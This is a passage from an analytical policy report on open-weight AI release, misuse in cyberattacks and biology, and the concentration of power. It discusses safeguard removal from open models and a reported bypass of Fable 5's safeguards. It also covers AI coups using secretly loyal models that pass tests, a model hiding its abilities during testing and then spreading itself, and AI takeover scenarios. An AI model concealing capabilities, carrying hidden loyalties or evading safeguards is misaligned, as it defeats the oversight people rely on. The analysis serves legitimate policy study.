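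He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behavior. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

But a state that polices its own citizens perfectly can still launch a first strike. And if one engineered pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom concludes that being able to survive such inventions in general requires global governance as well as policing. The necessary power could belong to an international institution, or to one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

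He argues that the hypothesis gives people one more reason to favor such powers, to weigh against the reasons for opposing them, but he does not conclude that the world should build either. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also repeats his earlier worry about singletons, that a bad world government might be impossible to correct.

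### From the urn to AI

This argument applies to AI only if the model supplies what would-be attackers lack. Bostrom's imaginary bomb is so dangerous because its ingredients are everywhere. If an attacker also needs a laboratory and years of practice, a model that provides only instructions may not be enough. The capability must also spread before anyone builds a defense against it.

Another premise is that controlling the model works better than controlling something else the attacker needs. For biology, Bostrom himself suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people can't buy their own synthesis machines. That would centralize control of DNA synthesis while allowing any number of AI developers. The last premise is that whoever controls the AI is less dangerous than the people this control restrains.

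*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes a rough opposite to that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which it is extremely unlikely that any capability will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without exceptional policing or governance. Nielsen takes both hypotheses seriously and sees many positions between them. The absence of such a capability so far doesn't settle which is right. To illustrate, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Fire would be unknown there until chemists understood it, and then anyone could burn the whole surface.

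Nielsen's most useful point for policy is that a technology's danger also depends on circumstances. A pathogen that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little harm in one that is already immune. So people can sometimes make a catastrophic technology less dangerous by changing those circumstances.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises a different objection, that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but if only one person in a hundred million wanted to, there would still be about 80 such people in the world. The objection is stronger if most of them also lack the patience and skill to carry out an attack, but a capable AI might change that.

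Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the urn is too crude a model because inventors don't draw at random. A mechanic can find a fault among thousands of parts because he knows how they fit together, and Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way to spot the dangerous ones early. He also warns that totalitarian control creates people who want to destroy civilization. If surveillance stopped 99% of attackers but made would-be attackers ten times as common, attacks would fall by 90% instead of 99%. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, his warning is a reason not to treat the number of attackers as fixed when comparing forms of control.

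### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, retrain the model or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to other people's copies.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this problem. The refusals depend on the same parameters as the model's other behavior, and anyone with the weights can change those parameters through further training. *Beyond the Binary* describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Licenses are also weak protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the models were allegedly put to Chinese military use.

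People can quickly remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions appeared with the safeguards deliberately removed. OpenAI had prepared for this by training the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions before deciding whether to publish it. This was the right test, because releasing the weights effectively gives the public every version that someone can make from them.

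Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that filtering out virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might reduce the risk of bioterrorism two- or threefold. The reduction is limited because a determined user can train the model on the missing material.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic could detect this because the group was using its service. Developers can't monitor people who run downloaded models on their own machines, so counts of known misuse probably understate the misuse of open-weight models.

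### What waiting is worth

Because nobody can undo a release, waiting keeps a choice open, and the benefits people miss in the meantime are the price.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing it would be worth +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or +2. Now suppose that six more months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but would reduce the benefit of a safe release from 10 to 9. The developer would then release the model only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 9, or +7.2.

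If the developer could recall the model at the first sign of trouble, limiting the damage to −3, releasing it now would be worth +7.4, slightly more than waiting. So the case for waiting in this example depends both on release being irreversible and on the developer learning something from the tests. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, waiting is worth +4.2, and if they catch none, it is worth +1.2, less than releasing at once.

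Waiting is worth less if people could get something comparable elsewhere, as in Commey's argument. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance that another developer publishes an equally dangerous model exceeds 87%.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that people underestimate the harm of holding open models back. It concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw, but warns that businesses and public agencies could come to depend on a few companies whose models they can't inspect or adapt. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence that milder measures can't handle the risk. It allows for independent testing before release.

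This position makes sense for someone who thinks that danger is unlikely or that waiting loses a lot. With the same payoffs, releasing at once is better if the chance of danger is below about 3%. Even at a 20% chance, it is better if the uncertainty lasts long enough. If each six-month wait loses another point and only the last one settles the question, seven waits are worthwhile but eight are not. But requiring confident evidence is hard to justify when a release can't be undone, since the most convincing evidence of danger may come from a model that is already public.

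### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually match today's best closed models within months. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in hacking skills at 6 to 7 months.

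These estimates are compatible because a model can catch up on general benchmarks before it catches up on hacking. They also measure how far models lag behind publicly available ones, so a developer that tests a model privately for several months and shares what it finds gives defenders extra time.

How much the lag helps depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. Suppose a closed model discovers a software flaw that open-weight models will be able to find six months later, and engineers take a month to write a fix. A cloud company that installs the fix within a week is protected well before attackers can use open-weight models to find the flaw. A hospital that takes nine months after that fix is ready to install it is exposed for four months. If the lag were three months, the hospital would be exposed for seven months, and the cloud company would still be safe. A longer lag mostly helps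 organizations that install fixes slowly, and does not help those that never install them.

### Cyberattack

Software defenders can examine their own code before an attacker sees the product, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. However, an attacker needs only one way in. An attacker may not care if its AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a defender's agent that crashes them has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the related point that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can.

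AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

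The institute disabled the models' safeguards for these tests, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. They are a better guide to what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards. If the six- to seven-month gap in cybersecurity holds, such a model should be available by mid-2027.

Attackers are already using weaker AI capabilities. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The resulting agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later versions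 may be stealthier.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This suggests that the balance between attackers and defenders currently depends heavily on whether organizations do routine maintenance. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough.

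Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual report, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is consistent with the later report, because the attacks it described relied mostly on old weaknesses.

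This evidence doesn't show how many attacks a ban on open weights would have prevented. The NCSC doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones, and attackers who lost one might switch to the other. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense. In the long run, defenders could gain the advantage if they use AI to remove flaws before products ship. The danger is greatest during the transition, while old systems remain in use and attackers can search all of them for flaws with little effort.

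### Biology

A pathogen is harder to defend against than a computer virus. It can spread to people who took every reasonable precaution, and vaccinating people takes longer than updating software because a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured, distributed and accepted. But a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, which gives defenders several places to intervene.

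*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that open models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation if they could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Most of that comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. It puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An added 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 takes about a third of a percent, or deadlier pandemics. The essay stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

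The essay concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, though it does not advocate release. It estimates that AI takeover and related dangers will kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, or about 1.6 billion people. Open models let outside researchers study AI safety more freely and make the public more aware of what AI can do. If they reduced that toll by even one part in 16,000, they would save as many people as AI-assisted bioterrorism would kill in a year.

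By the same arithmetic, if open models increased the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, the harm would double. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the conclusion rests on a judgment about whether open models reduce or increase that risk. A commenter on the essay saw little evidence that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and thought smaller ones provided most of the benefit. According to the essay, open release would be harmful once models can substantially accelerate AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

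There is much less direct evidence about biological misuse than about hacking. By mid-2025, several models had outperformed expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but a good score doesn't show that a beginner could carry out an attack. According to AI Frontiers' summary, the 2025 International AI Safety Report found it unclear how AI affects real-world attempts to make pandemic pathogens. An absence of attacks is only mildly reassuring when the main worry is one very rare event.

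Screening orders for synthetic DNA looks like the best defense for now. According to the essay, much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs. Screening would work less well against models that can help design new weapons. So a society with good screening might safely tolerate an open model that would otherwise be dangerous, until models improve further.

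### Building the defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned this idea into a general program he calls *d/acc*, for defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for "decentralized", because he favors technologies that let people protect themselves without handing power to a central authority, such as better air filtration and more secure software. The program resembles Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but Buterin hopes it will make a powerful central controller unnecessary.

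In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applies the idea to a scenario in which a single AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. He objects that the scenario has the leading AI's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If AI speeds up science, it should speed up medicine and security too. An attack that would succeed against today's hospitals and computers might fail against those of a few years later. Buterin acknowledges that his arguments are stronger the longer AI takes to arrive.

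Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety. Suppose an air filter costs $100 and gives its owner $40 worth of protection, while people nearby gain another $90 worth because the owner is less likely to infect them. The filter's total benefit exceeds its cost, but buying it isn't worthwhile for the owner. A government could correct this with taxes or subsidies, without centralizing AI development in one project.

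A more serious problem is that some attacks may remain cheaper than any defense, however much people invest. Bostrom makes this objection to relying on protective technology alone, and it applies just as much to d/acc, which can succeed only where an affordable defense exists and people can install it in time. Software defenses may well meet both conditions. For engineered pathogens, Buterin's optimism depends on buildings worldwide getting physical protection faster than people gain the ability to make new diseases.

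### Preparing society

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that only a few companies can afford to build the first model with a given capability, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Preventing the capability from spreading would therefore require controlling more and more organizations and ordinary computers. She proposes using the time before a capability becomes common, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

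If the cost of reaching some capability starts at $100 million and falls by two-thirds each year, it is about $1.2 million after four years and $137,000 after six. A rule that bound five companies at the start would eventually have to bind thousands of companies, and then individuals. Few people who fear concentrated power would want anyone to have the authority to enforce a rule that broad.

Özcan and colleagues say preparation might include stronger cybersecurity for power grids and stricter DNA screening. They combine these measures with standards for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and suggest that only verified users might get the weights of some advanced models.

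Toner's approach is weakest where adaptation takes longer than the buffer lasts. The current lag is between three and seven months, but legislatures can take years to pass a screening law, and hospitals often keep old computers for a decade. Discouragingly, the NCSC found that organizations had left well-known weaknesses unrepaired long before AI agents began to exploit them. Delaying the spread of a capability would give them more time, so preparation and restriction are partly complementary, though a year's delay is nearly worthless unless people use it to install defenses.

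### Waiting for a warning

Scott Alexander doubts that anyone needs to restrict open weights in advance. In August 2026, after more than a hundred companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models, he argued in Astral Codex Ten that governments are bad at preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should use their limited political influence on dangers that would give no warning.

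He expects misuse to come with a warning. Before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times more effective, it will make it twice as effective, and most attacks by terrorists so far have killed nobody. He thinks an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments ban open weights. Widespread hacking would also provoke a response long before it destroyed the internet. But a superintelligent AI that planned to take over would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, and by then it would be too late to start years of alignment research.

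Alexander identifies the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only mildly helpful. If attempts happen once every two years on average and this period lasts 18 months, there is a 47% chance that it passes without one. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If they become four times as frequent, the chance of no warning falls to 5%. His argument therefore depends on early AI assistance attracting more attackers, and there is little evidence about that yet.

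A ban would also come too late to recall models people had already downloaded. This is tolerable if the first warning comes while those models are only slightly dangerous, as he expects. But China produces the best open-weight models, so a ban in one country might not stop the next release. Bostrom is more pessimistic about relying on warnings, because a danger could become obvious only days or even hours before protection is needed, while international institutions take years to build.

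Misuse and takeover can also be hard to separate. One commenter on the bioweapons essay worried that a model could conceal its abilities during testing, so that its developer publishes the weights and the model then spreads on its own. The takeover attempt would come without warning, and nobody could reverse the release. Alexander expects the closed frontier's lead of about six months to limit this danger, since aligned closed AIs could warn people and help them prepare. But this depends on the closed AIs being aligned, and he says that nobody currently knows how to achieve that.

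## Concentration of power in whoever controls AI

Closing off the strongest models keeps dangerous capabilities from the public, but the developers still have them, and so does any government that can give developers orders. Some people fear that a few of these insiders will use AI to take control of a country or the world, and that nobody will be able to remove them afterwards.

### How a small group could seize power

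A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out illegal orders, and may fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove the need for their cooperation. AI could replace the people who might refuse, AI could be secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

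Large undertakings currently need many people, and their leaders have to convince those people that the work is acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. A leader with a big enough AI workforce could do without most of these people. If developers train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, the head of state can order a coup and nobody in the chain of command will object.

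A secretly loyal AI would pass its tests and do its ordinary work while serving whoever had tampered with its training. If it helped train later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and one of those systems might control an army's drones years later.

An organization with exclusive access to the most capable AI would be able to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. The gap between one company's AI and everyone else's could grow much wider if that company automated AI research first and its systems then improved faster than its rivals' did.

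Having fewer developers makes exclusive access more likely, since a single project has no rival with a comparable system. The number of developers has much less effect on whether AI replaces soldiers and officials, which depends on what governments buy and what instructions they demand. For example, five competing companies could each sell a president drones that obey only him.

Whether having more developers reduces the danger from secret loyalties depends on how much of an army a plotter needs. Suppose that at any developer there is a 5% chance that someone inserts a secret loyalty. If one developer supplies the whole army, the whole army has a 5% chance of being compromised. If five independent developers supply a fifth each, the chance that at least a fifth is compromised rises to 23%, while the chance that most of the army is compromised falls to about 0.1%. Splitting the supply therefore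 helps a lot if a coup needs most of the army, but 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Having rival developers also helps with detection, because outsiders with equally advanced AI have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

A country or company might also gain control without a coup, by becoming richer than everyone else combined. If a country that starts with a quarter of the world's output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, it will have 99% of world output after about 25 years. That would give other countries plenty of time to copy the technology or resist, so this route requires a lasting monopoly.

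Automation could leave ordinary people with less power even if many companies compete to provide it. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because citizens work and pay taxes. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, that reason would disappear. Elections would remain, but voters who relied on AI for advice might get answers that favor the companies that built it.

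### Why extreme stakes raise this risk

The more capable AI is, the more power its controller has. If AI raised productivity by only a few percent, a monopoly on it would make its owner very rich, and governments have dealt with rich monopolists before. But if AI can do the work of soldiers, scientists and officials, whoever controls it could in effect control the state. It is therefore hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity but that its sole owner would have no more power than other large companies.

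However, the owner needs an AI that obeys. Suppose there is a 40% chance that developers learn to make very capable AI do what its controller wants. A would-be dictator can rely on the AI only in those cases, and in the other 60% the main danger is the AI itself. If alignment research raises the 40% to 80%, the chance of an uncontrollable AI falls from 60% to 20%, but the chance that a would-be dictator has a reliable tool doubles. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to care who controls AI.

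### Lock-in

Dictatorships have so far been temporary, but 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why one that relied on AI might last. Workers couldn't bring it down by striking if machines did the work, and crowds couldn't overwhelm an automated army. An AI government could go on applying a ruler's values indefinitely after the ruler died. A regime that ruled the whole world, like a bad singleton in Bostrom's sense, would face no outside pressure.

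Suppose an ordinary dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling in any year, which gives it an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. The 0.01% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has observed such a regime, but it shows why people who worry about lock-in care more about whether a government can be replaced than about how good its first ruler is. Even well-meaning rulers have moral blind spots, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that those of the Romans or Victorians had become permanent policy.

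Independent powers offer some protection even if none is a democracy. Five dictatorships with their own AI would be bad for their own people, but each would still face pressure from the other four. Many companies under one government offer less of this protection than the same number of independent powers would.

### Would a human dictator be worse than an AI?

A single project may make it less likely that an AI takes over but more likely that a person does. In the example from the start of this report, a single project cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by 15. That is a good trade only for someone who thinks dictatorship is less than two-thirds as bad as extinction.

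In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively argues that a human dictator could be worse than an AI that seized power. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and society still does, while developers try to reward AI for being honest and kind and can monitor much of what it does. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person. Many people assume that a human dictator would be the lesser evil, because even tyrants share ordinary human tastes, such as a taste for friendship and games.

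However, neither the average AI nor the average person would seize power. Suppose we score everyone's values from 0 to 10, and only those who score below 2 would take over. AIs average 7, with a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows how their training will turn out. People average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the AIs that take over average 0.8 and the people who take over average 1.7. So the AIs that seize power have worse values than the people who do, although AIs have better values on average. If people's scores also had a standard deviation of 3, the people who take over would average 0.4, which is worse than the AIs that do.

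Davidson thinks a single scale leaves some things out. An AI might take over because its developers failed to make it defer to people, even if they mostly succeeded in giving it good values. A person who takes over is likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and may enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. People are also more likely to make a disastrous mistake while handling threats or dangerous technology, unless they take their AI's advice.

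He also gives reasons for doubt. A ruler whose position is secure has less need to mistreat people. Much more of future AI's training will probably consist of tasks graded automatically for success, which rewards productivity and may do little to make the AI kind. An AI with values shaped mostly by such tasks could use the future for something people would find worthless.

The main objection to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong was that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction. Few competent people want humanity to die out, but an AI with unintended goals might kill everyone as a side effect. People who survive under a dictator may one day live under something better. Another commenter replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so we can't tell from history what a ruler would do if he could replace everyone with machines.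 With that ability, Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity. If AI also lets a dictator's values outlive him, later change is less likely.

A different objection in the same discussion seems more damaging to Davidson's conclusion. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and is also likely to have worse values when it does. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of an AI takeover is 5% if alignment is easy and 50% if alignment is hard. Then 91% of AI takeovers happen when alignment is hard. An estimate of how bad an AI takeover would be should therefore be based mostly on the hard case, while today's friendly chatbots are good evidence about the easy one.

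### How many people should hold power?

The future may depend on how many people shape it, even if nobody in power is cruel. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates the best number of "powerholders", the people who collectively decide what happens after AI transforms the economy. It evaluates the results using one moral view, on which having twice as many flourishing societies is twice as good.

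The basic model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which is the correct goal in the model. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched galaxies. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.

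When space is auctioned, the easygoers bid for the nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones, which hold nearly all the resources. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves a fraction B / (B + R) of its possible value, or approximately none if there are no bodhisattvas.

Let p be the share of people who are bodhisattvas and q the share who are rivals. If N powerholders are a random sample of humanity, the expected fraction is

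p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies. Forethought's example sets p and q at one in 10,000. The table's middle column gives the results, and the last column adds a fourth group, discussed below.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value if one person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
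|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

When there are few powerholders, each additional one is another chance to include a bodhisattva. She is so valuable because nearly everyone else is happy to let her have the distant galaxies. Once the group is large enough to include several bodhisattvas and rivals, adding people increases both in equal proportion, so the expected fraction stays at one half.

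Beyond that point, additional powerholders only make the result more predictable. The bodhisattvas' share typically falls within about 11 percentage points of one half with 100,000 powerholders, and within about 4 with a million. Greater predictability doesn't matter to someone who maximizes expected value, but it does matter on a moral view that gives each additional galaxy less weight than the last. Forethought says such a view would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

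"Destroyers" change the result because one is enough to ruin everything. A destroyer might set off a physical process that wipes out the universe, or start a race through space that wastes most of the universe's resources. Adding powerholders is safe while the group probably has no bodhisattva, because there is almost nothing to lose. Once the group probably has one, each new member adds little benefit and might be a destroyer. If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, a group of 100,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. The expected value peaks at around 15,000 powerholders.

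These results depend heavily on rates that nobody knows. Forethought estimates the share of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses, for the shares of people with a strong commitment to doing good (0.1% to 50%), sound reflection (10% to 50%) and the right starting intuitions (1% to 100%). The product ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in a hundred people and destroyers stay at one in 100,000, the best number of powerholders is about 380. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in a million, the best number is about 91,000, and the future achieves only 3% of its possible value. Rivals may also be far more common than bodhisattvas. If they are a thousand times as common, the plateau is at 0.1% instead of 50%, so spreading power among more people hardly helps.

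Trade could still help even if most people are rivals. Suppose each powerholder mostly wants copies of himself, but values spending on some shared good a thousandth as much. None would fund the shared good alone, but if they all agree to give up one unit of private spending for it, everyone benefits as long as there are more than 1,000 of them. Forethought guesses that the value people place on a shared good, relative to private spending, is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and one. On that guess, a group of 1,000 could fund half of such goods and a group of a million could fund all of them, as long as that many people can make and keep a deal.

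Powerholders may also think better if equals argue with them. A lone dictator surrounded by flatterers and obedient AI may never hear a serious objection. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. A larger group might include someone who champions a rare but important moral idea, though that benefit should stop growing at about 10,000 people. In a group that size, at least one member would probably have asked AI to search every known value system for insights.

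Overall, Forethought estimates that 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders would be best. Bodhisattvas and shared goods favor the top of this range, while destroyers favor the bottom. Forethought gives destroyers less weight because the other powerholders could probably stop one, for instance by refusing to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments. It thinks the best number is probably above this range, since the model leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge.

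The range is far above the number of people who run frontier AI companies. If one chief executive controls each project, going from one project to five raises the expected value in the example from 0.01% to 0.05%. A single project that truly answered to 10,000 varied people would reach 43%. On this model, who can influence a project matters far more than how many projects exist, though the leaders of several projects could at least challenge one another's views.

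Even 10,000 people may count for less than the model implies, because it assumes they differ as much as people chosen at random from all of humanity. The staff of one laboratory or the friends of one president would share a background and many opinions. Forethought acknowledges this is a serious problem for small groups. This problem makes coups look worse compared with slower kinds of concentration, such as rising inequality among millions of owners.

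### Would a monopoly be safer?

If AI makes some weapons cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against, somebody has to stop others from building them, and that may require stronger AI than anyone else has. 80,000 Hours grants that a monopoly could reduce this danger, the pressure to cut back on safety, and the risk of war between great powers. The argument for a monopoly is strong for someone who expects such weapons soon, because no government can take back the AI that can design them once it has spread.

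Enforcement requires a large advantage over the people it restrains, but many people could share control of the few systems that enforce the rules. 80,000 Hours also argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could manage the same dangers. It adds that trying to get a monopoly could be more dangerous than having one, because the fear of a rival's victory intensifies the race.

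In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an AI safety researcher draws a warning from the McCarthy era and the American surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. The Soviet spies and the terrorists were real, but the researcher thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. These examples are good evidence that governments use real threats to justify excessive power. They are weaker evidence about a threat that could kill billions, which might warrant much greater restrictions.

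Another defense of concentrated power is that rule by one person might turn out well. 80,000 Hours mentions that someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a race toward unsafe AI, and that AI could create so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone rich while giving up little. This might reassure a person who mainly wants everyone alive today to live well, because even a slightly generous ruler could make that happen. That future would still score close to zero in the moral diversity model if the ruler neglected the distant galaxies. So people who agree about what a ruler would do can still disagree about how much would be lost.

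A ruler would also have to stay generous without any outside pressure. If he can't lose power, he faces no consequences for abandoning his generosity when other people's interests become inconvenient. 80,000 Hours expects those willing to seize power to have other bad traits as well. A ruler could ask an AI to challenge his opinions, but he could also tell it to stop.

Open release may also leave power concentrated, because people need hardware to run the models they download. A group with a thousand times as much computing power as another can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Windows on Theory observes that AI has grown by using more computing power in ever larger data centers, the opposite of the shift from mainframes to personal computers that earlier hackers hoped would spread power. The author still thinks laws and institutions can decide how to divide the resulting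 power.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a public research commons with its own frontier-scale computing power, because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and universities can hardly reach the frontier that their research made possible. He concedes that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it would do more for independent research than for the balance of power. It would let outsiders test claims and look for hidden loyalties, but a company with far more hardware would still have the larger AI workforce.

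Taking power from companies can also hand it to governments. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. A US order in June 2026 showed on a small scale how much control over access a government already had.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received the order to suspend foreign nationals' access. The letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg. The order covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out all users because it could not reliably check their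 nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the danger in any detail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, later gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

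Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimizing the problem, but the government's case was hard to judge because the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority. The Commerce Department has often used that law to send private letters restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but an order against all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented. The Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out.

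About a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American AI.

The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that 18 days had passed since the government's action. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government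 earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

The order took effect within hours on a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. That speed would have been valuable if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, but it also let them act before anyone outside the government could examine their reasons. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

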